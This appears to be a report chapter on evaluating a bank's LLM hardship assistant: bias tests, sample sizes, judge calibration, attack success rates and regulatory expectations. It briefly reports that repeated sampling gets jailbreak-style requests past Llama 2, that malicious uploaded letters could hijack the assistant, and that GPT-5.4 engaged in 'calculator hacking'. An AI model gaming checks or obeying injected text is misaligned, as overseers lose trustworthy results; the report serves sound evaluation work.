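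Counterfactual pairs avoid the first part of the objection because both versions contain the same relevant facts. But they can't reveal an unfair rule about employers' letters, because either both versions include the letter or neither does. The bank needs parity testing to detect that kind of problem and counterfactual pairs to check whether identity itself changes the assistant's response.

Yu, Park and Moon separate the possible causes of a gap:

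total difference = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies.

For a hiring tool, they count education and experience as qualifications, and names and addresses as proxies. Separating the two can reveal effects that cancel out. If one group's qualifications raise its average score by three points and its addresses lower it by three, a simple comparison of average scores finds no difference. The result depends on how the tester classifies each detail, and some classifications are debatable. For example, an address might matter for a job that requires staff to arrive quickly in an emergency.

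Researchers at Mount Sinai gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds (Mount Sinai, *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, 2025). The models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ patients, and more advanced scans for patients with high incomes, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. The clinical details were the same for each background, and neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported the differences. Some differences could still be defensible in principle, since a homeless patient may need a different plan after leaving hospital. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues later ran a similar test on GPT-5 with 500 cases and found no improvement over GPT-4o (*New Model, Old Risks?*, 2025).

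### Fixed pairs or a search for biased cases

A fixed set of paired requests can estimate how often the assistant treats two groups differently, provided the requests resemble those it will receive. An adaptive search looks for individual examples of different treatment. A tester or program might try a name, get a slightly colder reply, and then change the job, neighbourhood and customer's tone until the assistant approves one version and refuses the other.

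As with other adversarial testing, the number of examples found is weak evidence of how common the problem is. Suppose an assistant has no bias, but random variation makes it favour A in 3% of pairs and B in another 3%. A search through 1,000 pairs would find about 30 that favour A, and a list of those 30 could look like strong evidence of bias. The tester should rerun each example and also try it with other names from the same groups.

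A supervisor who wants to know whether group B is at a disadvantage needs a rate, with its confidence interval and a description of how the bank chose the cases. Examples from an adaptive search can justify asking for that measurement, but they can't replace it.

A discrimination claim may need both counterfactual pairs and figures on real outcomes. One customer's claim depends on how the bank treated that customer, so a repeatable pair based on their own request could be very persuasive. A claim for a whole group needs evidence of a pattern. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims that its screening software discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Yu, Park and Moon explain that in US cases of this type, claimants first show a disparity in outcomes, and the employer can then argue that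 the disparity comes from criteria the job requires. Claimants would therefore start with figures on real applicants, and either side could use counterfactual pairs to argue about the cause.

For its own testing, the bank can use an adaptive search to choose which conditions to test, then measure the gap with fixed pairs. If the search suggests that the assistant becomes stricter with group B when customers write angrily, the bank can write 400 angry requests that were not part of the search and run each one with both sets of names. As with other failures under pressure, it should then weight the gap by how often real customers write angrily.

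## How many tests are enough, and can the scores be trusted?

Suppose the bank tests its assistant on 200 hardship questions picked at random from real customer messages, and the assistant never promises a payment pause. An assistant that makes this false promise 1% of the time would still have about a 13% chance of getting through 200 such questions without a failure.

### How many clean passes rule out a failure rate

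If the assistant fails on a share p of questions, it passes one random question with probability 1 − p, and n questions in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. To rule out a failure rate of p with confidence C, the bank needs enough questions to make such a lucky run improbable:

(1 − p)^n = 1 − C.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

For a failure rate of 1% and 95% confidence, this is ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.07, so the bank needs 299 clean passes.

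| Failure rate to rule out | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 180 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 917 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 9,206 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 92,099 |

A shortcut for 95% confidence is that the failure rate is probably below 3/n if n random cases produce no failures. This works because ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. The bank's 200 passes are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as 1.5%, or 75 false promises a day if the assistant handles 5,000 conversations.

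A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the bank would need 473 cases instead of 299 to rule out a failure rate of 1%. It also can't fix the fault, rerun the failed case and report zero failures, because the fix creates a new version and the count has to start again.

### A published figure that is too low

IMDA's figure of roughly 10,000 prompts for catching a 0.01% failure with 99.99% confidence comes from Safeer Mohiuddin's guest article in the AI Verify Foundation's pilot report. The formula shows how far off it is:

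ln(0.0001) / ln(0.9999) = −9.21034 / −0.000100005 ≈ 92,100.

A tester who stopped at 10,000 prompts would miss the fault 37% of the time, not 0.01%. The mistake may come from dividing 1 by 0.01%, which gives the number of prompts that produce one failure on average, although many samples of that size will contain no failures.

The few hundred cases typical of the pilot fall much further short. If 300 random cases all pass, the bank can rule out a failure rate above about 1%. This is useful for common mistakes, but the bank learns little about rare ones.

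### Why the cases must resemble real use

The formula treats every case as an independent random draw from the questions customers will ask. A golden set doesn't meet this condition, because experts choose its questions. Suppose one customer in ten mixes English with Polish, but the test questions are only in English. The assistant could pass 3,000 tests and still fail all of those customers, a failure rate of 10%.

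Rewording test cases doesn't help much either. Thirty stories, each written in ten wordings, count as somewhere between 30 and 300 independent cases, depending on how often the wording affects the result. Questions that developers used to tune the prompt are even weaker evidence. Commey therefore uses the small suites to detect changes and says they are too small to estimate reliability in live use.

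The bank therefore needs a separate random sample of real messages to estimate a rate. OpenAI did this with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations for *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. That sample left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and everything that came through the developer interface, so its rates don't describe an application like the bank's.

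### Estimating failures too rare to see

Banks are unlikely to run 92,000 cases for every risk. They could instead test more heavily where failures cluster, then correct the estimated failure rate for the uneven sampling. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on school mathematics problems built from templates, with about 100,000 versions of each. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000 runs. Measuring a failure rate that low with plain random sampling would take about ten million runs.

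The failures clustered around certain values. In one template, 82% of the failures of the model gpt-oss-20b came from problems containing the fraction 2/7. Kim and colleagues' program learned which values caused trouble, tested them more often and gave each resulting failure less weight. It needed up to 156 times fewer runs for the same precision. It could also distinguish between models whose ordinary scores look alike. On one template, two models with accuracy above 99.9% had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

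The bank could use the same weighting. Suppose 1% of its customers have lost one of two jobs, and it makes them half of a 1,000-case test. Each of these cases then counts as 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 of a case. If the assistant fails on 50 of them and on no other customers, the estimated failure rate is

50 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.1%.

A simple random sample of 1,000 would have contained about ten such customers and perhaps one failure. But the improvement applies only to the cluster the bank already suspected. Even with no failures in the 500 tests on everyone else, their failure rate could still be 0.6%, six times the estimate.

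A second approach works in stages. The tester finds the most severe tenth of replies, generates more prompts like the ones that caused them, and finds the most severe tenth of the new replies. After three rounds, the tester has reached replies with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000, without running thousands of cases. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this approach to estimate how often models produce extremely long replies, in some cases from only 200 runs. Their prompts came from a mathematical procedure that selects fragments of words, and they warn that the results do not show how often such replies would occur in live use. The method is better suited to comparing two models using the same procedure.

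A third approach extrapolates from the worst cases in a small test, as Jones and colleagues did with 900 questions. Their forecasts of the highest risk from any single question were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) similarly used 30% of 7,725 harmful requests to predict the worst results among the rest, and reports a reliable match. However, the requests were 309 originals in 25 wordings each. A random split probably put versions of the same request on both sides, which would make the forecast easier than with new requests.

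Replaying real conversations also has limits. OpenAI's forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was on a form of cheating called calculator hacking, which was forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 but occurred at a rate of 35.2. OpenAI attributes this mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the live one. A bank could make the same mistake if its test copy of the case system responds differently from the real one.

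*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that underestimates can hide real failures, while overestimates can lead auditors to investigate the wrong problem. When the failure is a false promise to someone in debt, underestimating is usually worse, so the bank should plan for the upper end of the forecast.

### Running the same case again

An assistant that completes a task correctly 90% of the time will complete it correctly eight times in a row only

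0.9^8 ≈ 43%

of the time. The makers of τ-bench call this measure pass^k, where k is the number of runs. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, which is almost 100% here. A bank that reads a supplier's "pass rate over eight runs" should check which one it is.

The 43% figure holds only if every task is equally reliable. If four tasks in five always succeed and the rest succeed half the time, the average is still 90%, but about 80% of the tasks will succeed eight times in a row.

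The right figure depends on what the bank wants to claim. A customer who asks once faces a 10% risk of a wrong result. To claim that identical requests get the same correct treatment, the bank needs the figure for repeated runs.

Repeating questions does not replace adding new ones. If failures depend mainly on the question, running 200 questions five times each without a failure still leaves an upper bound on the failure rate near 1.5%, despite the 1,000 passes. When money is short, IMDA suggests running the full set once and repeating a smaller group, such as prompts with borderline results. It also recommends looking at the lowest and highest scores across runs as well as the average.

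Some developers try to improve reliability by running the model several times and taking the majority answer. This removes random errors but not those the model makes consistently. In Kim and colleagues' tests, failures became more concentrated on a few inputs as the number of runs per vote increased.

### When a language model does the marking

The calculations so far assume that every pass or fail verdict is correct. In practice, an LLM judge often gives the verdict because people are slow and expensive. Commey roughly estimates that grading 1,000 replies costs $10 to $50 with an LLM judge and more than $1,000 with human graders.

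IMDA warns that LLM judges can favour longer answers, give inconsistent verdicts and share the weaknesses they are meant to detect. A judge may also favour answers from its own family of models. Leigh Bates of PwC lists this risk in the Singapore pilot report but says the firm had not observed it in its own assessments.

In adversarial testing, many judges count any reply other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the reply is harmless, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues note in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. An attack that fools the application may also fool the judge. The score can also be misleading if the judge resembles the application's own filter. If the bank uses the same model for both, both may miss the promise in "We'll get that pause sorted for you", and the test will report that the filter caught every promise.

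To calibrate a judge, the bank asks hardship staff to grade a sample of replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. If the staff disagree about what counts as a promise, they need to settle the definition before the bank compares their grades with the judge's verdicts. The comparison gives the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of acceptable replies it passes.

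These two numbers allow a correction. Suppose the judge flags 6% of 1,000 replies, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%. The flagged replies include real failures and false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.77 ≈ 3.9%.

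| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 31 | 8 | 39 |
| Acceptable replies | 29 | 932 | 961 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Almost half of the flagged replies are false alarms, and the judge misses eight real failures. If the judge had flagged only 2% of replies, the formula would give a negative failure rate, because false alarms alone should lead it to flag about 3%. For rare and serious failures, a person should therefore read every flagged reply and a sample of those the judge passed.

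The formula dates from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges and adds a confidence interval that allows for error in both the test and the calibration. If the bank measured its judge on 100 real failures and 200 acceptable replies, the 95% interval around 3.9% would run from about zero to 7%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, so grading 2,000 acceptable replies instead of 200 would narrow the interval to about 2% to 6%. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot, such as ten replies of each kind, to decide which kind needs more grading.

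The correction can also make a comparison worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) focuses on the correction's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge, 0.77 for the bank's judge and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the calibration.

J can also differ between the systems under test. On a set of biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 and 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

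Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of correct replies changes, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. Fiedler's results are a reason to check that condition whenever the model changes, so the bank should have staff grade some of the new version's replies instead of reusing the old error rates. Its report should give the raw rate, the corrected rate with its interval, and J for each version.

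### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Two firms that attack the same assistant can report very different attack success rates, even if both work carefully. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons don't support the conclusions drawn from them. The rate is usually the share of the attacker's goals that were achieved, not the share of individual attacks that succeeded, and researchers differ on how many attempts they allow for each goal.

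In one published comparison, a new attack succeeded on 89% of goals and an older one on 31%. The older attack got one reply per goal, while the new one got 392 and kept the most harmful-looking. A request that works only once in 100 attempts would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues sent ordinary harmful requests to the model Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best specialised attack in another study had reached 88%, though with a different judge. A firm that sells a sophisticated attack should therefore show that it works better than repeating an ordinary request.

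The goals may not be harmful either, in which case a high success rate is weak evidence about safety. One widely used set of 160 "harmful" prompts includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the set's ten prompts on political activities and found only one where answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy.

Judge errors can make two equally vulnerable systems appear to differ. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, half the attacks succeed against each system, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured success rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes a different mix of mistakes on each system. It would produce these figures if it caught 76% of successful attacks on the first system and counted 16% of failed ones as successes, with corresponding rates of 90% and 30% on the second.

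Rando and colleagues add that suppliers may update closed models without notice, so two test campaigns run a month apart may have covered different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining success precisely, checking that the goals are really harmful, and reporting the judge's errors separately for each system and attack method. A comparable report for the bank could look like this.

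| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Goals | 40 goals involving false promises or other customers' accounts, and how the testers chose them |
| Success | The reply states or implies a pause without staff approval, or a case opens on the wrong account |
| Attacker | A logged-in customer who can't see the system instructions |
| Attempts | 20 conversations per goal, each with up to 15 messages |
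| Counting | The share of goals achieved at least once, and the share of all conversations that succeeded |
| Application | Date, model version, settings, instructions, documents and filters |
| Judge | Sensitivity and specificity on this version, and whether staff confirmed the successes |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval based on 40 goals, not on 800 conversations |

If the testers achieve ten of the 40 goals, the rate is 25%, with a 95% interval of about 14% to 40%. If a second firm then achieved 35%, that would not show that the assistant had become weaker. None of this matters much if the purpose is only to find faults to repair, because one reproducible failure is useful even without a rate.

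### Pass marks by severity

A single average score is a poor pass mark. IMDA warns that an application with 99% accuracy may pass even though the remaining 1% of its answers are dangerous. IMDA recommends reading the failures before accepting the result, then setting a stricter pass mark if they are worse than expected.

Chance also affects which assistants pass. Suppose the bank requires 95% on 100 random questions. An assistant with a true failure rate of 8% would still pass about 18% of the time. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%, the bank could allow only one failure in 100, but that rule would reject an assistant that fails 2% of the time in about 60% of tests. With 500 questions, the bank could allow 16 failures with the same confidence and would almost always accept the assistant that fails 2% of the time.

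The bank could set its marks by deciding how many failures of each kind it can tolerate at 5,000 conversations a day.

| Failure | Highest acceptable rate | What that allows | Evidence before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold or clumsy tone | 5% | 250 a day | At most 16 failures in 500 random cases |
| Leaves out the three-month limit | 1% | 50 a day | No failures in 299 random cases |
| Promises a pause | 0.01% | One every two days | No failures on any known case, plus further safeguards |
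| Opens a case on a stranger's account | None | None | Ordinary code that blocks the action, with its own tests |

Random testing for a promised pause would take nearly 30,000 cases without a failure. The bank can still require zero failures on every case it knows about, but IMDA acknowledges that an application that meets this requirement may fail on an unusual case. If the bank can't run enough tests to support the rate it wants, it should reduce the harm a failure can do. For example, the screen could show a fixed notice beside every hardship reply, stating that payments remain due until staff confirm a pause in writing.

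## What evidence regulators ask for

Most financial and medical regulators describe what a firm must be able to show, such as good outcomes for customers, and let the firm choose the tests. A regulator can fine a firm for breaking a binding rule, but guidance usually carries no penalty of its own.

### British finance: existing rules and a page of examples

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how British financial firms treat their customers, has no separate rulebook for AI. An FCA blog post said "we are not going to introduce new regulations for AI" (quoted in FOW, 2026). Firms liked this policy but struggled to work out how existing rules applied to new uses of AI. Early in 2026, a parliamentary committee told the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year.

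The FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026) on 19 October and last updated it on 1 December. It collects examples of good and poor practice from the FCA's supervision, its contact with firms and its testing programmes. According to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the examples cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. They help firms apply existing rules. Latham & Watkins expects closer supervision and advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and to have evidence ready.

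The testing a British bank must do therefore follows mainly from those existing rules. The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to monitor the outcomes those customers get, so the bank needs evidence from real use. For the hardship assistant, it could count how many customers missed a payment within a month of asking about a pause, and compare vulnerable customers with others.

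For operational resilience, British banks must also identify their important services, set a limit on the disruption each can tolerate, and test whether they could stay within those limits in severe but plausible scenarios. One scenario for the bank is that its model supplier goes offline on the last day of the month, when many payments fall due. The test would show whether staff could handle the hardship requests without the assistant. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* that the FCA warns in its October examples about depending too heavily on suppliers.

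Larger banks also answer to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises their financial soundness. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, lists the PRA's 2023 statement on model risk among the documents relevant to AI. The statement applies to banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements, and the PRA expects independent validation of their models. The statement's definition of a model includes non-numerical outputs, so it can cover a language model.

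Because this assistant can take actions, such as opening a case, the bank should also read the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). The page, from late November, sets out what the regulator expects of firms and technology providers that develop or deploy AI agents in financial services.

### Testing live with the regulator's help

AI Live Testing is the FCA's programme for firms that are ready to use an AI system on the British market. FCA staff and the FCA's technical partner, Advai, help participants develop, assess and deploy the system. The FCA named seven firms in the first group, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The firms asked how to evaluate a system, monitor it once live and manage its risks. According to Credit Connect's *FCA launches new AI testing initiative*, one use under test was support for resolving debts, which is similar to what the hardship assistant does.

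The FCA started work with that group in October 2025. QA Financial (2026) reports that a second group began testing in April 2026 and will continue until the end of the year. The FCA plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027.

The FCA's AI live testing service is voluntary, and firms compete for places. The statement launching it does not set out a policy position on AI, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA publishes feedback statement on AI live testing service*. The coming evaluation could still influence what supervisors regard as good testing, but it will describe only firms that volunteered and won a place, and firms with weaker testing may have been less likely to apply.

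### US banking: new guidance that leaves out generative AI

American banks have long tested their statistical models under a practice called model risk management. If a bank uses a formula to predict which borrowers will default, for example, someone other than its developers examines the formula. The bank also compares the predictions with the defaults that follow, and keeps checking in case the predictions get worse. For 15 years the main reference was SR 11-7, guidance issued in 2011.

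On 17 April 2026, three federal agencies replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The Federal Reserve issued the new text jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It divides validation into three parts, which the last column of the table applies to the hardship assistant.

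| Part of validation | What it involves | For the hardship assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Reviewing the design, assumptions, data and developers' tests | Ask why the search should find the current policy, and whether the golden set would reveal a failure |
| Outcomes analysis | Comparing outputs with what happened in the real world | Check whether customers who were told they might get a pause did get one |
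| Ongoing monitoring | Checking whether performance holds up as products, clients or markets change | Rerun the regression suite and read a sample of live replies after each policy change |

Validation normally comes before first use. If a bank urgently needs a model sooner, the agencies suggest limiting its use or watching it more closely. They also expect "effective challenge", which means critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get changes made. A tester who reports a fault but can't delay the release would not qualify.

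However, a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore doesn't cover the hardship assistant, though it does cover an ordinary default model in the same bank. The agencies add that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover. A bank can still follow the table voluntarily, and I expect many will, since their validation teams already work this way.

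The guidance is not binding, even for the models it covers. The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act if poor management of a model leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely.

In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, the OCC said the agencies planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. Meanwhile, supervisors are questioning banks directly. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that their questions include whether a bank can control increasingly autonomous systems.

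The OCC then gave its examiners a framework for banks' use of "Super Intelligence", its term for AI, in areas that include customer service and credit decisions (OCC, 2026). The framework's 16 components include testing, performance monitoring, documentation, supplier risk and extensions to model risk management. Examiners may therefore now ask about the assistant that the April guidance left out. According to AiSeek's *OCC releases supervisory framework for bank use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC announced the framework on 4 November, and it imposes no enforceable or prescriptive requirements.

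The umbrella group for state bank agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, has published similar material that examiners may use: questions, document lists and risk tiers (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). So a small bank outside the main audience of the April guidance could still face detailed questions about its tests.

### The Treasury's 230 control objectives

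The US Treasury released a framework for managing AI risk in financial services on 19 February 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler (2026). It contains a questionnaire on how far a firm has adopted AI and a matrix of 230 control objectives, which firms can implement in stages. Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions* explains that the framework turns NIST's voluntary, general AI risk framework of 2023 into more specific guidance for financial firms.

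Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs* notes that the Treasury's partnership with the industry calls the new framework "industry-led". More than 100 financial institutions helped develop it. It is a useful checklist for finding gaps in a bank's test plan, but it isn't a supervisor's rule. Part of its background has since changed. KPMG (2026) lists SR 11-7 among its references, but the agencies withdrew that guidance two months after the framework came out. NIST's draft guide to automated benchmarks is also voluntary.

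### Medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its purpose is to diagnose or treat disease, with some exceptions. Before selling a device, the maker usually has to show that it is safe and effective, or substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The evidence concerns the device and its intended use, so a good test score for the model alone would not be enough.

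In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that makers of AI-enabled devices test them on data kept separate from the training data and report results for different groups of patients. If a clinician works with the device, the maker may need to test how well the two perform together. The draft also covers cybersecurity and monitoring after release. These are recommendations, but the law requires makers to show that their devices are safe and effective.

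Updating a device can require a new application if the change is significant. Since 2022, the law has let the FDA approve certain changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Under guidance from December 2024, a plan for an AI-enabled device has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

Suppose a device sorts patients' messages by urgency. Its change plan might allow retraining if the new version finds at least 95% of the urgent messages in a set of 1,000 held-out cases and does no worse for any age group. If the new version meets these criteria, the maker can release it without a new application. A frozen regression suite works well for this kind of check. Planning for a supplier's replacement model that doesn't exist yet would be harder, since the maker has to describe the change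 specifically enough for the FDA to judge it.

The FDA has sought outside advice on generative AI from its Digital Health Advisory Committee, which doesn't make rules. In November 2024 the committee discussed devices that use generative AI, and a year later it discussed mental health devices that use it. A device that writes free text still has to meet the ordinary legal standard, even though its maker can't list every possible output in advance.

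### The European Union's duties for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act is binding and explicitly requires testing, but its strictest testing requirements apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess a person's creditworthiness, as well as many medical devices. An assistant that only explains the hardship policy would probably not be high-risk, but it might be if the bank extended it to judge whether a customer could afford to repay.

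Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to test it before release against predefined metrics and probabilistic thresholds. The thresholds must suit the system's purpose, but the Act doesn't set numerical values. The provider may also test under real-world conditions, subject to safeguards. A bank that builds a system and puts it into service under its own name can count as the provider.

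Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The provider must state the accuracy measures and results in the instructions for use. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise when people interact with it. It must also resist attempts to exploit its weaknesses, such as inputs designed to make it fail. The provider could hardly demonstrate this resistance without attacking the system, although Article 15 does not prescribe red-teaming.

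The EU AI Act explicitly requires adversarial testing for the most powerful general-purpose models, those classed as posing a systemic risk. That duty falls on the model's developer. A bank that builds a high-risk system on such a model still has its own duties under Articles 9 and 15.

The Act as passed in 2024 set a start date of 2 August 2026 for high-risk uses such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Firms can check the dates in the EU's Official Journal before planning around them.

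EU banks have a separate duty to test their defences. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, significant financial firms selected by supervisors must undergo penetration tests at least every three years. Testers imitate real attackers and target the live systems that support critical services. If the hardship assistant were part of such a service, testers might try to break in through it.

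### Singapore: a voluntary kit and a financial regulator

IMDA's Starter Kit is voluntary. IMDA regulates media and telecommunications, while the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) supervises banks, so a bank does not satisfy its supervisor just by following the kit.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 and took comments until 31 January 2026. It planned to give firms 12 months to adapt after it issued the final version. The proposed guidelines cover generative AI and agents. MAS would expect each firm to keep an inventory of its AI uses and rate each use by its potential impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. Firms would then set controls according to the rating, including testing before release, monitoring afterwards, and keeping enough records for someone else to reproduce and audit the results.

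MAS guidelines are not law, but MAS can take a firm's compliance into account when it assesses the firm's risk. Under MAS's proposal, the bank would be expected to have test evidence in proportion to the risk, and the Starter Kit describes methods for producing it.

### Can government model tests replace the bank's own?

Government bodies such as CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain test frontier models, the most capable ones available. They have expertise that most banks lack, and developers sometimes give them access before release. If these bodies find that a model gives real help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, a bank has no good reason to repeat the work, since its own testers would probably do it worse.

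These results provide much less evidence about the hardship assistant. A government tester examines a particular version of the model, usually for risks to national security or public safety, without the bank's policy documents or its tool for opening cases. Even if a test showed that the model resists 95% of attempts to hijack it through malicious documents, the bank would still have to test its own application with malicious letters. The assistant reads letters that customers upload, and its code may give the model more power to act on them than the test did.

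The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies likewise note that similar conventional models can present different risks at two banks. They accept outside validation of a supplier's product, but also describe continued checks that it remains fit for purpose. Their guidance doesn't formally apply to generative AI, though the reasoning is also relevant there. In Britain, a firm may face enforcement if it can't produce evidence that it tested, validated or oversaw its use of a third-party model, according to WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), which is a law firm's interpretation and not an FCA ruling.

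A government test result is therefore most useful for choosing a model and deciding what to attack first. It can replace the bank's own test only if the risk comes almost entirely from the model and the bank uses the same version with equivalent safeguards.

### Doubts about the person in the loop

Many firms respond to concerns about AI by promising that a person will check its work. That person may approve each action before it takes effect (human in the loop) or watch the system act by itself, with the power to intervene (human on the loop). The OCC's framework includes both as controls.

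Some officials have begun to doubt how much human review achieves. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that keeping firms accountable overall matters more. A bank could have a clerk approve every recommendation and still have nobody accountable for the assistant as a whole.

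Firms put more trust in human review. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), firms in an FCA review of AI and cyber resilience reported that human oversight "remains critical" and described human approval for higher-risk actions. The two positions are compatible, because a person can be a valuable safeguard when reviewing a few risky actions but a poor one when approving thousands of routine ones.

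The benefit of human review depends on how many mistakes the reviewers catch, which the bank can measure. Suppose the assistant makes 50 wrong recommendations in 1,000 requests. The bank secretly adds 100 other wrong recommendations to the reviewers' work and stops any they approve from affecting a customer. If the reviewers catch 70 of the 100, about 15 of the 50 real mistakes will get through. With only 100 planted cases, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from 60% to 78%, so the number of real mistakes that get through could be from 11 to 20.

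Some legal rules depend on this kind of review. In the United States, certain software that advises clinicians is not a medical device if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for its advice and so need not rely mainly on it. But the physicians in the skin study sometimes relied on a model when it was wrong. The EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output.

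### Where the rules favour one kind of test

Fixed test suites are well suited to regulators' demands for repeatable records. Under the AI Act, the technical file must include the metrics used, along with test logs and reports dated and signed by the people responsible. For the FDA's change plans, the maker must set the criteria before it knows the result, and MAS, in its proposal, asks for reproducibility. A bank can meet such demands most easily with numbered test cases, pass rules that don't change, and saved replies.

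Where regulators demand resilience, as in Article 15 and the EU's penetration tests, adversarial tests are better evidence than fixed suites, because replaying old attacks doesn't show that a firm can withstand new ones. Resilience also includes coping with failures that involve no attacker, such as a supplier's outage. Anand and colleagues report that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. A bank would test such a plan by rehearsing a breakdown with its staff.

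| Regime and its standing in December 2026 | Evidence it asks for | What the firm chooses |
|---|---|---|
| UK, FCA: binding general rules, with non-binding AI examples | Real-use evidence on customer outcomes; scenario tests of important services | Fixed or adversarial tests of the application |
| UK, AI Live Testing: voluntary | Evaluation and monitoring of a live application | Whether to apply |
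| US, April 2026 model guidance: not enforceable | Validation, outcomes analysis and monitoring, but not for generative AI | All tests of an LLM application |
| US, OCC framework for examiners: not enforceable | Testing and performance monitoring are among the topics | The kind of test |
| US, Treasury and NIST frameworks: voluntary | Controls for managing AI risk | Whether to use them, and how |
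| US, FDA: binding device law, with non-binding guidance | Tests of the whole device; preset criteria for planned changes; sometimes tests with users | The detailed method, subject to FDA review |
| EU, AI Act: binding law, with high-risk duties postponed under the May 2026 agreement | Whole-system tests against preset measures; resistance to attack; monitoring after release | Thresholds, attack methods and whether to run a real-world trial |
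| Singapore, MAS: guidelines proposed in November 2025 | Testing, monitoring and reproducible records in proportion to risk | The kind of test |
| Singapore, Starter Kit: voluntary | Fixed and adversarial tests of the whole application, plus component tests | Whether to use it |
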